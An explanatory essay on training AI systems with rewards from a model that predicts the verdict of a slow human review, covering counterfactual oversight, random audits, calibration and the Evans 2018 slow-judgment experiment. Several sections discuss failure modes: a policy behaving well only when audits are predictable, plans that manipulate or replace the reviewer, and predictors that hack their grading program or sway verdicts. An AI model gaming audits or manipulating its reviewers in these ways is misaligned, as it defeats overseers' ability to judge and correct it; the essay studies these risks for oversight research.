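# Training AI on the predicted verdicts of a slower, more thorough review

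## Why a verdict can come too late to train on

Training on predicted verdicts is a proposed way to teach an AI system from judgments that take hours or months to reach. The system in training, called the policy, writes an answer. A second model, the verdict predictor, estimates what a slow and thorough review of that answer would conclude, and the training program immediately uses the estimate as the policy's reward. People fully review a small sample of answers and use the results to keep the predictor accurate.

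The proposal rests on a distinction between fast and slow judgments drawn in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018). A fast judgment takes a person about thirty seconds or less. A slow judgment may need long reasoning, research, experiments and conversations with other people, as when a researcher reads a new paper carefully before rating it. The two often agree, but they differ in cases like the following invented one.

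A company asks a language model whether a faster way of saving records in its database could ever lose one. The model writes a three-page argument that it could not. An engineer reads the argument in ten minutes and gives it 0.8 out of 1, because the definitions look right and each step seems to follow from the last. A colleague then spends two days checking it. He rebuilds the argument line by line, writes a small program to test the fifth step, and finds that the step holds only if two saves never begin at the same moment. In this database they often do, and then a record disappears, so he fails the argument, which counts as 0.

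Two days is a fair price if the company is about to adopt the new method. The trouble starts when somebody wants to use such verdicts to train the model that wrote the argument. (Some bad arguments would survive the two days as well, because nobody can locate the flaw in the time available; these "obfuscated arguments" matter most for debate between AI systems.)

### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It begins by switching at random. Over many rounds, training strengthens the choices that brought more reward, until the thermostat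 heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is called its policy.

When the policy is a language model, it has a very large number of adjustable values that determine how probable each possible next word is. Its "choice" is a whole answer, which normally gets a single score. The training program then adjusts the values to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score doesn't show which sentences made the answer good or bad.

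One widely used recipe shows the step in detail. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, used it for the reasoning model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the training program computes for each answer *i* with score *r*:

A(i) = (r(i) − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes an answer more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative, and the size of A sets how strong the effect is. Suppose the policy wrote four arguments about the database, and ten-minute readings gave them 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the flawed argument, which scored 0.8, gets A ≈ +1.4, and training encourages it more than any of the others. If the two-day verdict of 0 replaces the engineer's 0.8 and the other three scores stay the same, the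 average and the standard deviation both become 0.2. The flawed argument then gets A = −1, and training discourages it.

Each training step changes the model only a little, because a large change could damage the many abilities it starts with and because one score carries little information about three pages of text. Training therefore takes many steps. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 for the first version of its model, each on 512 answers (16 to each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million scored answers in total. This was feasible because scoring took very little time or compute. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or ran the policy's code against prepared tests. Even small academic experiments need many scores. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to two billion parameters for 600 steps, using 8 answers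 to each of 64 prompts per step, or 307,200 scored answers per run.

No answer key exists for the database argument, and people cannot read answers at that rate. The usual way out is a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate people's ratings and then supplies the scores itself. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which clip was better. A neural network then learned to give each clip a reward *r* such that

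probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until such predictions match people's choices. Language-model developers later adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

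People needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. A reward model can only reproduce the kind of judgment it learned from. A few seconds of looking may be enough to judge a robot's movements, but it is not enough to judge the database argument. Even a reward model that had learned perfectly from ten-minute readings would give the argument a score of 0.8.

### What it would cost to review everything

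Five hours per review is a modest assumption, less than a third of the two working days in the database case. Evans and colleagues use the figure for a person checking the facts in a video lecture that seems useful at first but turns out to be full of errors. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with them, describes the difficulty the same way: a single training example takes five hours of work to produce.

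The figures below are invented to show the scale. They are for a training run with 100,000 scored answers, where a quick reading takes ten minutes, a slow review takes five hours, and a person works 2,000 hours a year.

| What people do | Hours of work | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow review of every answer | 500,000 | 250 |
| Quick reading of every answer | about 16,700 | about 8 |
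| Slow review of 1% of answers | 5,000 | 2.5 |

Thoroughly reviewing a random 1,000 answers takes less than a third of the labour of skimming all 100,000, but the other 99,000 get no human score and have to be scored some other way. For a run as large as DeepSeek-AI's, reviewing every answer for five hours would take about 27 million hours.

Hiring more reviewers would not let a developer run the training steps in parallel, because the answers at step 2 come from a policy that step 1 has already changed. If each of the 600 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiment had to wait two days for its verdicts, the waiting alone would take 1,200 days. The developer could instead keep training and apply the verdicts when they arrive, but they would then describe answers from an older policy, and the current policy may no longer write anything like them.

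### Pay the quick judgment, wait, or predict

The same problem arises in other fields. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes it at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that listeners would return to over sixty days. A show released last week has no sixty-day figure yet. Spotify could use early behaviour, which is available almost at once but reflects the goal imperfectly. It could also wait two months, or predict the sixty-day figure from the data so far. A developer who wants to train on slow verdicts has the same options.

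**Rewarding the quick judgment** is the easiest option to set up and fits existing training methods, but its drawbacks grow as training goes on. The policy's reward is the engineer's 0.8, or the output of a reward model that imitates such scores. In the workshop slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans argues that a quick signal may work well at first because it correlates with the slow judgment, but that the two eventually diverge. The database case suggests why. An argument can earn a higher ten-minute score because it is sound or because its weak assumption is somewhere a ten-minute reader will not test it, and the reward is the same for both. Researchers call it reward over-optimization when the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

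**Waiting for the slow verdict** rewards the AI for what its designers care about. Evans describes the ideal as an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. Waiting also requires the labour and delay worked out above. A developer might accept both where a few hundred scores would be enough, for instance to choose between finished models, but step-by-step training needs far more.

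Predicting the slow verdict keeps the slow judgment as the goal and supplies a score in moments. The verdict predictor is a reward model trained on two-day verdicts instead of the quick impressions an ordinary reward model learns from. If past reviews have failed most arguments that a database will never lose a record when they left out simultaneous saves, the predictor can give this argument a low score for the same omission, without finding the flaw in the fifth step.

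Training on predicted verdicts has its own problems. The predictor needs slow verdicts to learn from, and these are scarce because the review is slow, which is also why the predictor is needed. Evans lists this missing data as one of two basic problems. The other is that slow judgments draw on mathematical reasoning, scientific experiments and moral deliberation, so forecasting them well in every case might take an AI as capable as the people who make them. Predictions can also be wrong. The Arbital page *Human in counterfactual loop* considers a system that acts on its forecast of what a human overseer would approve, which removes some of the dangers of automation but not this one. The danger is greater in training than for a forecaster working alone, because the policy gets more reward whenever the predictor errs in its favour.

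Verdicts are also harder to predict than podcast listening, because a slow review may give no early signal. A listener's first week helps predict the second month, and the Spotify model could revise its estimate every day. But at the end of the first day of his review, the colleague could have been satisfied with every line he had checked.

### The whole loop

The proposal combines predicted verdicts with a small amount of real review. Here *v* is the verdict, *f* is the predicted verdict, and *p* is the audit probability, the chance that any given output gets a real review.

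1. **Output.** The policy receives a question and writes an answer.
2. **Predicted verdict.** The verdict predictor takes the question and the answer and returns *f*, for instance 0.8 for an 80% chance that the slow review would pass the answer.
3. **Reward.** The training program pays *f* to the policy at once and adjusts the policy, then goes on to new questions.
4. **Occasional audit.** With probability *p*, the answer also goes to reviewers, who carry out the slow review in full and return *v* hours, days or months later.
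5. **Recalibration.** Engineers add the audited answer and its verdict to the predictor's training data and update the predictor, so that of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% pass. The updated predictor then scores the answers that the policy writes next.

Steps 1 to 3 run on computers and are much faster than steps 4 and 5, which depend on people. Christiano and colleagues used a similar loop in 2017, in which the policy practised, people compared clips and the reward model was refitted, all at the same time. Their human answers came back within seconds, but with slow verdicts the policy may go through hundreds of updates before the first audit returns.

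In the database case, suppose the predictor is still poorly trained and gives the flawed argument 0.8. The training program uses that score as the reward, so the policy becomes a little more likely to write similar arguments. With *p* at 1%, this argument will probably never reach a reviewer. But if the policy goes on to write 300 arguments that skip over simultaneous saves, reviewers will read about three and fail each one. The predictor can then learn to give lower scores to all arguments of this kind, including those nobody has read. By then, the earlier rewards will already have shaped the policy, and only later training can undo their effect.

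Wang and colleagues' experiment audits a random sample of answers, replacing the ordinary reward with a trusted score and applying a penalty if the ordinary reward was too high. This is possible because the trusted score comes from two larger reward models and arrives immediately. When people are the reviewers, the audit comes after the reward, and its main use is to correct the predictor.

The next sections describe each part of this loop, starting with the verdict and what the predictor has to forecast.

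## What the model is asked to predict

Most answers in the training loop never reach a reviewer, so the verdict predictor usually forecasts the result of a review that nobody will carry out. The forecast has a definite meaning only if the designers have specified that review. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about clips of simulated robots, worked on this problem in a series of blog posts, hosted on Arbital, about keeping AI systems under human control.

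### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano starts from machines that trade assets, operate heavy equipment or fight wars, and from three familiar ways of supervising them. A fully autonomous machine runs without supervision. With a human in the loop, the machine does what a person tells it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. He adds the human in the counterfactual loop, where the machine consults a person very rarely and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. ("Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened under conditions that did not arise.)

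Each time the machine needs guidance, it goes through these steps:

1. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one toss in 100,000.
2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for a judgment. The person may answer long after the machine has acted.
3. On heads and tails alike, it predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin had come up heads.
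4. It uses that prediction as if the person had actually said it.

In training on predicted verdicts, the audit probability *p* corresponds to the chance of heads in Christiano's proposal, the verdict *v* to the person's judgment, and *f* to the prediction. Christiano's machine both predicts and acts, whereas the training loop uses one model to predict and another, the policy, to act. The policy receives the prediction as a reward instead of an instruction.

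*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a common distinction between control, which works before or during an action to prevent failures, and oversight, which either sets policy or happens after the action. A slow review happens after the action, so it is a form of oversight, but a prediction of its verdict can shape the action beforehand, as control does.

Because the machine doesn't wait for the review, one person spending five hours on each review can complete 400 a year, which is enough to cover 40 million decisions if each has a 0.001% chance of being reviewed. The reviewer can also take days over each decision, which should reduce human error. The reviewer could even be a group. Christiano's extreme case is a whole democracy, which he thinks is possible, apart from some practical issues, because the answer can take so long to arrive.

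He involves people because nobody can write down every goal in advance. A rule such as "buy any asset whose price should be higher tomorrow" will fail when a government freezes the asset or the purchase is illegal. A system that predicts a person's objections can cover cases that whoever wrote the rule never thought of.

### A forecast that depends on the coin

Written out, with *x* for the question and *y* for the answer, the predictor estimates

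f(x, y) = expected value of v, given x, y and that the coin came up heads

For a pass-or-fail verdict, the model predicts the probability that an answer would pass if it were reviewed. This is like a bookmaker's odds on a match that rain may cancel, where all bets are void if nobody plays. The odds describe what will happen if the match takes place, and bettors can check them against the matches that do. The model's prediction likewise concerns an ordinary review that may not happen, and it can be checked against the answers that people do review.

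This works only if neither model can predict which answers the coin will select for audit. Suppose engineers instead audit only answers written on Mondays, and both models can see the date. The audits correct the predictor on Monday answers, so flawed database arguments come to earn low rewards on Mondays, but the same arguments may keep earning high rewards on other days, when nothing corrects the predictor. Training then teaches the policy to be careful on Mondays. Every audit looks good, but there are no observed verdicts for answers written from Tuesday to Sunday. An unpredictable coin removes the problem because the audited answers are then the same mixture as the unaudited ones, apart from chance.

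Christiano concedes that nothing guarantees a good enough predictor for a complex subject. But he argues that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, so adequate ones will exist by the time AI reaches a broadly human level. Evans warns that forecasting slow judgments in every case may take an AI as capable as the judges. Both can be right, but a developer who wants to train weaker systems now may not have a good enough predictor.

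### Why some reviews have to happen

If a system could reason about more remote hypotheticals, its designers might not need reviewers. They could ask it to "Predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you," without ever training Bob. Christiano cautiously assumes that the review must sometimes take place, so that the predictor has a concrete event to forecast. He gives two reasons for keeping its probability above zero.

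One reason to consult reviewers regularly is to collect training data. A sophisticated system might need little of it, just as anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without having seen a box dropped. For a weak system, regular consultation may be the only source of good predictions, although many similar systems can share the data and the work of collecting it. The other reason is to keep reviewers in practice, because someone consulted once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano considers this a weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One reviewer could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines by examining a few decisions a day or a month.

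He also claims that with a strong predictor, every failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that people would have made too. If the database loses a record after the company adopts the new method, engineers could use this to find the cause by giving the original argument to a reviewer who hasn't heard about the loss. If the reviewer fails the argument, the predictor was wrong to favour it, and if the reviewer passes it, the fault lies in the review. Training adds another possible cause, because a policy can correctly receive low rewards for bad arguments and still not learn to stop writing them.

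Christiano expects a system with a weak predictor to make errors that a person would have caught, but not to fail by having preferences different from the person's. This is less reassuring in training, where the predictor's errors can raise the policy's reward.

Even a weak predictor might do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure, and Christiano proposes a way to test this. Engineers record the context of a set of decisions, people deliberate on each at length, and the engineers then check whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicted the outcome. For database arguments, the test could compare the average squared error, (score − v)², of an engineer's ten-minute scores with that of the predictor's scores. The engineer's 0.8 for the argument that later failed has a squared error of 0.64, while a predictor's score of 0.3 would have an error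 of 0.09.

Christiano thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker if the AI wins. He applies this even to autonomous weapons, where he thinks passing the test would answer the most common human rights concerns, but not his own more serious worry that such weapons make killing cheaper and less risky. A win would show only that the AI predicts the outcome of deliberation better than a hurried person does, on the kind of cases in the test.

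### A random sample compared with a fixed training set

Developers usually collect and label data, train a system on it, and then deploy the system. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two known weaknesses of this routine. The world changes, so the data gradually becomes less relevant, and the data may contain spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold only in the training set. If most of the failed database arguments in a fixed set happened to be short, a predictor could learn to give short arguments lower scores. The policy would then get higher scores by writing long ones.

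The standard remedies are to keep collecting data while the system is in use and to make the data resemble the cases it will meet. Counterfactual oversight does both as fully as possible. Any output may become a training example, and the coin decides whether it does only after the system has produced it. Christiano says this gives a formal guarantee. If the system cannot predict the coin, the audited cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the audited cases must also behave well on the others.

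That guarantee covers typical behaviour better than rare disasters. If a dangerous kind of error turns up once in a million outputs and the coin selects one output in 100,000 for audit, an audit will catch an example about once in 100 billion outputs. Slow reviews weaken the guarantee further, because their verdicts are about outputs from an older version of the policy. Christiano's learner can use information about time to anticipate trends, but this helps only as far as the trends are predictable.

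He thinks the full scheme is overkill for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random-number generator to choose their examples. He uses the extreme version to check that a very robust solution is possible with fairly few resources, so that developers can expect to find an adequate one.

Christiano describes the system as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, whereas machine learning researchers would normally say that it is trying to solve a problem and that the evaluator supplies helpful examples. On Christiano's description, how the evaluator works is part of the definition of success.

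### Deciding what counts as the review

The question "What would a slow review conclude?" has no answer until the designer settles several details, including who the reviewers are. The engineer who built the database and an outside specialist in data storage may reach different verdicts on the same argument. If the reviewers change halfway through training, the earlier verdicts come from a different review than the one the model should now predict.

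The designer must also say whether the review ends after two days, when the reviewer is satisfied, or when the consequences are visible. In Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano points out that some work is easiest to judge afterwards, such as a building, which either serves its purpose or collapses. But he warns that the longer the delay, the more likely the best-scoring plan is to compromise the reviewer's ability to judge it, perhaps by replacing him with a more agreeable reviewer.

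He suggests having a second AI help the reviewer check early on whether a plan is safe in this respect, so that the reviewer can wait to see whether it is effective. He also suggests giving almost the maximum reward for honest work and very little when anyone detects manipulation. If the reward is 0.95 for honest work, 1 for successful manipulation and 0 for detected manipulation, then manipulation has a higher expected reward than honest work only when its chance of success is above 95%.

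A review's verdict also depends on the reviewers' tools. The colleague found the flaw in the fifth step by writing a test program, and a review limited to reading might have missed it. If reviewers may use AI help, they can ask it sub-questions, ask it for a better alternative to compare with the original, or have a second AI look for flaws in the argument. All of this is practical because reviews are rare. But changing the assistant changes the review, so the designer has to record which assistant took part and decide whether older verdicts still count.

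Reviewers should not see the predicted verdict, because it could influence their own. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes this danger for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If everyone trusts an oracle that predicts a share price will fall, people sell and the price falls. A reviewer who sees a predicted verdict of 0.9 may likewise read less critically and pass the answer, making the prediction come true. Dai therefore requires independent labelling, in which the prediction stays in a protected system until a program compares it with the finished verdict. It does not protect reviewers from the policy's answer, which they have to read and which may be written to impress them.

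Finally, the designer needs a rule for combining verdicts when reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers judge each argument independently, and each has a 70% chance of passing a particular one. If the verdict is the average of their votes, the correct prediction is 0.70. If it is a majority vote, the correct prediction is 0.78, and if all three must pass the argument, it is 0.34. A predictor trained on one rule would be badly calibrated for another, even with the same arguments and reviewers.

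### The actual review, the ideal review and the truth

People can read a predicted verdict of 0.9 as a prediction of what the actual review would conclude, what an ideal review with unlimited time would conclude, or whether the answer is correct. These are easy to confuse because they often coincide.

Suppose the policy writes a better argument about the database that deals properly with simultaneous saves. One step assumes that a record will survive a power cut once the disk reports it as saved. The rules of the review allow reading and running test programs, but not cutting the power to the company's disks. The colleague takes his two days, concentrates on the simultaneous saves, finds nothing wrong and passes the argument. With unlimited time under the same rules, he would eventually have read in the disk maker's manual that the disk may report a save before finishing it, and failed the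 argument. But the manual describes an older model. The company's disks finish every save before reporting it, so the argument is correct.

| What *f* might refer to | Value in this case | Whether an audit can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of the actual two-day review | 1 | Yes, by carrying out the review |
| Conclusion of a review with unlimited time | 0 | No, because nobody can carry it out |
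| Truth of the argument | 1 | No, unless the facts come out some other way |

Here the two-day review is right by luck. If the manual had been up to date, the argument would have been wrong and the review would still have passed it.

Audits pull the predictor towards the actual review in either case. Suppose the predictor has picked up the manual's warning during training and gives the argument 0.1, as the ideal review would suggest. The audit returns 1, so the squared error is 0.81, whereas a score of 0.9 would have given 0.01. Recalibration then moves the predictor towards 0.9, even if the manual is accurate and 0.1 was the better score. With enough audits, the predictor learns what these reviewers conclude in two days, including the errors caused by what they habitually overlook.

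Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the gap between a score and the value it stands for. An overseer B gives an agent A the score B(y) for an output *y*, but B cares about the output's value, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot tell in which direction the score is off, then raising the score is the same as raising the value from A's perspective. According to the page, this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. In the database case, a policy trained on disk manuals and past verdicts could learn that two-day reviewers don't read the manual, which is a very predictable error.

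A developer can still learn something about the other two targets. Engineers could give twenty-day reviews to a few arguments that had already passed a two-day review and count how often the verdict changed. That would measure the gap between the two reviews, though the twenty-day one would still fall short of the ideal. The truth sometimes becomes known too. A lost record proves the argument wrong, though a year without one doesn't prove it right. Where waiting is practical, the designer can make the year part of the review, and an audit can then check the outcome.

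### Objections on the forum

Dai argued in a post that a simple program which only measures the distance between prediction and verdict leaves the predictor nothing to manipulate. In the discussion that followed on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex Turner objected that this program is itself a physical system, so the predictor's output could in principle affect it, and that making the program hard to hack still leaves a system "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than when people produce the verdict after seeing the prediction.

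Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't push a model towards hacking its grader. If training produced one that did so anyway, he would treat it as an inner alignment problem, in which the trained system has a different aim from the one it was trained on.

Dai later changed his mind. In training rounds without hacking, a predictor that tries to be close to the verdict behaves identically to one that tries to get a good mark from the grading program, so their behaviour can't distinguish them. He then noticed that even a predictor trying to be close to the verdict could get closer by changing the verdict. Designers would need a predictor that acts as if it had no influence on the verdict even when it does, which Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to arrive at. Nobody in the thread settled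 whether training can produce one. The worry seems remote for a model that only returns a number, and more serious for one that can run programs or search the internet.

A commenter named Ofer worried that a predictor might sacrifice accuracy now to make later predictions easier. In the training loop, it might give scores that steer the policy towards answers with easily predictable verdicts. His example was a training algorithm that scrambles the whole model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success, so the models that survive tend to be good at securing future successes. Dai thought that ordinary gradient descent on the current round's error would work against this. Ofer agreed, but kept his objection for evolutionary algorithms. Another commenter, evhub, thought that models with longer-term aims might still appear because they could be simpler for training to find. Christiano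 thought that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on maximizing reward within a single round.

Another comment under Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles* concerns several developers who each flip their own coin to decide whether to hide their predictor's forecast. One company may hide its forecast from its reviewers while a rival's public forecast sways them, so each predictor learns from verdicts that others have influenced. The commenter suggests that they all use the same random draw, which would require competitors to coordinate.

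Dai also listed problems that independent labelling and a random coin don't solve. A predictor might foresee that a hostile party will take control of the verdicts, and so start giving the scores that party would want. Designers invite a version of this if they define the verdict as whatever the results database will contain in three months, since that includes entries made by an intruder. Forecasts of slow verdicts are normally inexact, and Dai asked whether this could itself be unsafe, because an inexact forecast of a person's judgment might amount to the judgment of someone with different values.

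## Learning to predict slow verdicts from few examples

An AI that predicts a slow review's verdicts needs examples of them to learn from, and even a large effort produces few. One example is scientific replication, in which researchers repeat a published study on new data to see whether the finding holds. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting programs on the outcomes of 402 replications, which took several large research projects to produce. Of these, 252 were in psychology, 8 in sociology and 5 in education. A company that wanted verdicts on database arguments would have to pay for every one itself.

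### Quick judgments as side information

Evans and colleagues suggest collecting a few slow judgments along with many quick ones. They compare human thinking to a calculation that can be interrupted at any time and whose answer usually improves the longer it runs. An early answer takes far less time and still carries information about the final one.

Suppose the company has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time. It could use them all for 200 five-hour reviews, or it could do 100 of those reviews and use the other 500 hours for ten-minute readings of 3,000 arguments, including the 100 that get full reviews. With the second plan, the predictor would learn from 3,000 arguments instead of 200, and 100 of them would have both scores.

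Ought names two ways to use the quick scores. Engineers can train the predictor on them as noisy labels, or rough versions of the verdict, and then correct it with the real verdicts. They can also use them as a regularizer, an extra term in training that keeps the predictor close to the quick scores unless the slow verdicts justify a departure. Evans adds the option of giving the predictor each new case's quick score as an input, so that it could learn, for instance, that only half of the arguments with a ten-minute score of 0.8 go on to pass the slow review.

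That last option needs a person to read every new answer, which is too much work in a long training run. Quick judgments can therefore help while the predictor is learning, but they are normally missing when it scores the policy's answers. Evans listed predicting slow verdicts without quick judgments as future work.

If all 3,000 readings miss simultaneous saves, the predictor can learn about them only from the 100 slow reviews. A pilot study by Evans and his collaborators suggests that slower work is worth paying for. They compared two mixes of judgments with the same total labour cost, one with about ten quick judgments for every slower one and the other with about two. Evans concluded that giving people time for research or calculation helped the models predict the most thorough judgments.

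### The 2018 experiment

Existing collections of film reviews, scores for academic papers and legal verdicts contained slow judgments, but did not include quick judgments by the same people or record how long they spent. Evans and colleagues therefore built their own dataset from two tasks.

In Fermi comparisons, people estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. They could not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The correct answers came from the professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact, an American website. In both tasks, people gave a probability from 0 to 1, aiming to minimize its squared distance from the correct answer.

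Each person answered the same question three times. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 for the medium one and another 180 for the slow one. For Politifact statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers first tried paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but struggled to design a payment that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the Fermi answers. They recruited volunteers through social media for the main experiment. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, on 2,379 Fermi questions and 1,769 political statements.

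The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow judgment. To imitate a shortage of slow labels, the researchers hid some during training. Light masking kept the slow judgment for 10% of person-question pairs, and heavy masking kept it for 3%. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, none hidden | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, none hidden | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
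|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Copy similar people (nearest neighbours) | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorization, as in film recommendation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network version of the same idea | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Regression on all judgments of the question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
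| Give the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Give people's average answer, knowing the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Always answering 50% had an error of 0.138. The error would have been 0.25 if the target were the truth, which is either 0 or 1, but here the target was another person's probability, which was often somewhere in between. The best method for Fermi cut the 0.138 error by 29% with every slow label available and by 17% under heavy masking. For Politifact, the reductions were 10% and 7%.

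In an experiment, a predictor that gave the correct answer with certainty was worse at predicting people's judgments than one that always said 50%, because the people were often unsure or wrong. This result measures the difference between the truth and the verdicts of the actual review.

The best method ignored both the text of the question and the identity of the person. It pooled everyone's judgments about a question and fitted a straight line through them over time. The researchers took this as a sign that something was wrong with the data, and concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. They gave three reasons:

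- Slow judgments were only a little better than fast ones. They recommended tasks that need more thinking and research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly.
- They could not tell differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally skilled. Half of them had answered five questions or fewer, so the researchers wanted more answers from each person, practice questions and less ambiguous wording. They also wanted richer responses, such as written reviews, since a probability about a yes-or-no fact carries little information.
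- The algorithms could not make use of the questions themselves. There were fewer than 2,500 in each task, and the language models of the time overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of a general pattern. The proposed remedy was a much larger dataset made up mostly of fast judgments, or a task better suited to language models that had already learned from other text.

The final problem matters most for verdict prediction. The researchers picked the test cases at random from the whole dataset, so other people's judgments on the same question were often available. In the training loop, the policy has just written the answer, so nobody has judged it yet. As the researchers point out, a model that relies on other people's judgments cannot handle a question that no human has answered.

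The "slow" judgments also took far less time than a two-day review. People had at most just over four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for a political statement. The experiment is best read as an early attempt to set up the problem, and its error figures are little guide to what present models can do.

### Why the predictor should give a probability

For a pass-or-fail review, the predictor can output the probability of passing, so that an argument with a 99% chance gets more reward than one with a 51% chance. If it output only "pass" or "fail", both arguments could get the same reward, and training would not favour the one more likely to pass. The probability can also show engineers when the predictor is unsure. Ought wanted systems that recognise unfamiliar cases, where they could ask a person for guidance or take an action known to be safe.

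Squared error is a suitable training target because the true probability minimizes it. If an answer has chance *q* of passing and the predictor gives it *f*, the expected squared error is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *q*. The second term is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains even when the predictor knows the right probability. For pass-or-fail verdicts, researchers call the average squared error the Brier score.

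A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers pass. Suppose it gives each of 100 answers a 0.8 probability of passing, and reviewers pass 60 of them. The calibration gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The squared error is 0.04 for each of the 60 passes and 0.64 for each of the 40 fails, so the average is 0.28. This is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time.

Calibration alone is not enough, as the following predictors show on the same 100 answers.

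| Scores given | What happened | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to all 100 | 60 pass | No | 0.28 |
| 0.6 to all 100 | 60 pass | Yes | 0.24 |
| 0.9 to 50, 0.3 to the other 50 | 45 pass in one group, 15 in the other | Yes | 0.15 |

If 60% of answers pass the slow review, a predictor that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless as a reward, because no answer scores above its group's average and training has no answer to reinforce. For replication forecasts, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) likewise distinguishes calibration, which measures whether forecasts match outcomes on average, from the Brier score, which also rewards telling strong studies from weak ones.

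Engineers measure calibration across a range of scores by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of answers that passed. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Estimating it takes many verdicts. Even if answers scored 0.8 pass exactly 80% of the time, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten audited answers will pass, so ten audits are too few to show whether a bin is off by 0.2.

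More deliberation doesn't guarantee calibration either. In the 2017 pilot, people who spent longer on Politifact statements became slightly more accurate and much more confident, and their squared error tended to rise.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling, which adds only one number, the temperature. The method converts a probability f into log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), divides by the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature of about 3.4 would turn the predictor's 0.8 into 0.6 and its 0.95 into 0.70. The answers keep the same ranking, so the predictor becomes better calibrated but no better at telling good answers from bad.

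Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, applied this method to models that predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. After scaling, the expected calibration error was 0.02 to 0.03. They also had to correct for the acceptance rate, because their models had learned from equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, whereas conferences reject most submissions. At a conference that accepts 30%, a score of 0.8 from such a model corresponds to a probability of about 0.63. A verdict predictor trained on equal numbers of passes and fails would need the same correction, adjusted as the policy's pass rate changed.

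### How well models predict slow outcomes

Conference decisions are a good test of predicting human review because several reviewers and a senior reviewer examine each paper before deciding. Konan and colleagues tested models on submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, after removing author names and other clues to the decision. Half the papers had been accepted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple statistical model that used features such as length and number of figures was right 61.1% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 65.6% without special training, and the team's own model, which looked at images of the pages, reached 68.3%.

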